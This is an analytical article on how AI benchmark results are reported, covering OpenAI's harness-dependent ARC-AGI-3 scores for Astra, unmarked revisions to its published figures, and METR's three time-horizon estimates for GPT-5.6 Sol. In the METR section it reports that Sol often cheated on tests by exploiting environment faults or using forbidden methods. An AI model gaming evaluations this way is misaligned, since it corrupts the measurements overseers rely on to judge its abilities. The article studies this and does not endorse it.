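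At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so its method of remembering the game affected the score much more than its reasoning effort did. Quoting 99.9% also means choosing the best of six results, a mild form of the selective disclosure that was a problem on Chatbot Arena. That result was only 1.3 points higher than the one at maximum effort, and the other five were public.

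ARC Prize runs each test once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Its testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that at retail prices. If ARC Prize enforced the limit on another expensive model, that model would be at a disadvantage.

The Standard harness score is more useful for choosing between companies' models, because it comes closest to testing them on equal terms. Codex users will get the memory features anyway and may care more about the adapter score. The adapter also arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

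### What OpenAI claimed and what newspapers reported

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. Its table listed this score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote did not include the 62.7% or the fact that the other models had played without those settings.

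OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at a press briefing. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

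OpenAI chose favourable conditions but did not conceal them. The harness used documented features that any developer could switch on, the footnote disclosed it, and ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. Both scores came from the same model, whereas Meta had advertised Maverick with the score of a version nobody could download. The comparison with Sol and Opus 5 was unfair, however, and OpenAI hardly needed it, because Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness.

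The comparison with Opus 5 looks especially weak. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, says its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the harness may have helped in ways that ARC Prize would not allow. But if the claim is even roughly right, most of the gap between 99.9% and 30.2% came from the software around the models.

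Press reports varied in how they presented the scores. Buntz (2026) put both in the launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison also gave both, with their costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* repeated Brockman's remark and reported that Astra had reached human parity on an independent test. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the outlet later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and concluded that OpenAI was not hiding anything.

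Reporters could make this correction quickly, without a leak, a second test or a former employee, because ARC Prize had published the full table. Exposing a misleading claim this way takes much less work than comparing the two versions of Maverick did, though the correction does not reach everyone who saw only the larger number.

### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI was less open about changes to the rest of its results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies listed Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2%. Later that afternoon the listed rate was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. The score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83%. OpenAI's page now lists 87.8% again.

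Some of the changes made Astra look better, but others helped its rivals. Two Claude models scored higher on a health test, and Sol's score on the new vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which narrowed Astra's lead. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy, and the page now shows 5.5% again. The hallucination rate fell by 2.8 points for Sol and 2.2 points for Astra, so OpenAI probably changed something about the test rather than rerunning Astra until it did better.

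A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published score was 99.9%. The revision has a fairly innocent explanation. The ARC Prize table shows that 98.6% is the adapter result at maximum effort and 99.9% is the result at high effort. OpenAI had apparently switched to the best result at any effort, which is the rule it states below its tables.

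OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and setup, and that its corrections reflected its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on tests at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the setup often changes until launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, and described how a company can rerun tests under different conditions to get a better score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the document meant to explain the hallucination test didn't give the number of questions.

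OpenAI changed the figures without marking the changes or explaining them on the page, so readers could not rule out that it had rerun its tests until it liked the results, though nothing published proves that it did. Chen suggested that companies which revise a score should report what changed about the test. As with the two harnesses, customers saw only one figure at a time, which was a bigger problem than the existence of several figures.

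Some reporters had become more careful about test conditions by November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but added that the models used different reasoning settings. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

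### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026. It usually summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures this by giving the model more than 100 software tasks and recording how long each takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours without stopping.

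GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same harness. It sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and on that basis METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

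An invented example shows how the rule can change the result so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon above 16 hours. Discarding the four attempts that involved cheating gives 50%, or three out of six, and a horizon of about 16 hours.

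Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding it is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. For Sol, discarding these attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

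METR gave a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours for its lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The second range is almost uselessly wide, since 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. More importantly, the first range contains neither of the other estimates. An ordinary margin of error covers chance variation under one way of scoring, so it does not show that another defensible way would produce a very different answer.

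METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a single estimate, 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This more usual format is easier to read, and it is adequate when the scoring rule makes little difference. For Sol, reporting only the standard figure would have followed METR's method but given readers a false sense of precision.

The three figures also changed what the press wrote about. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* led with the cheating, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the choice of scoring rule. Sol would have looked slightly disappointing with a headline figure of 11.3 hours and sensational with one of 270 hours.

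METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve this publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it published an unflattering account of Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also had to rely partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

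When an evaluator publishes several figures, a company can still quote the one it prefers, as OpenAI did with ARC Prize's two scores for Astra. ARC Prize could recommend each score for a different question. METR, by contrast, said none of its estimates was a robust measure of Sol's abilities, so a company that advertised the 270-hour estimate would have had to ignore that warning.
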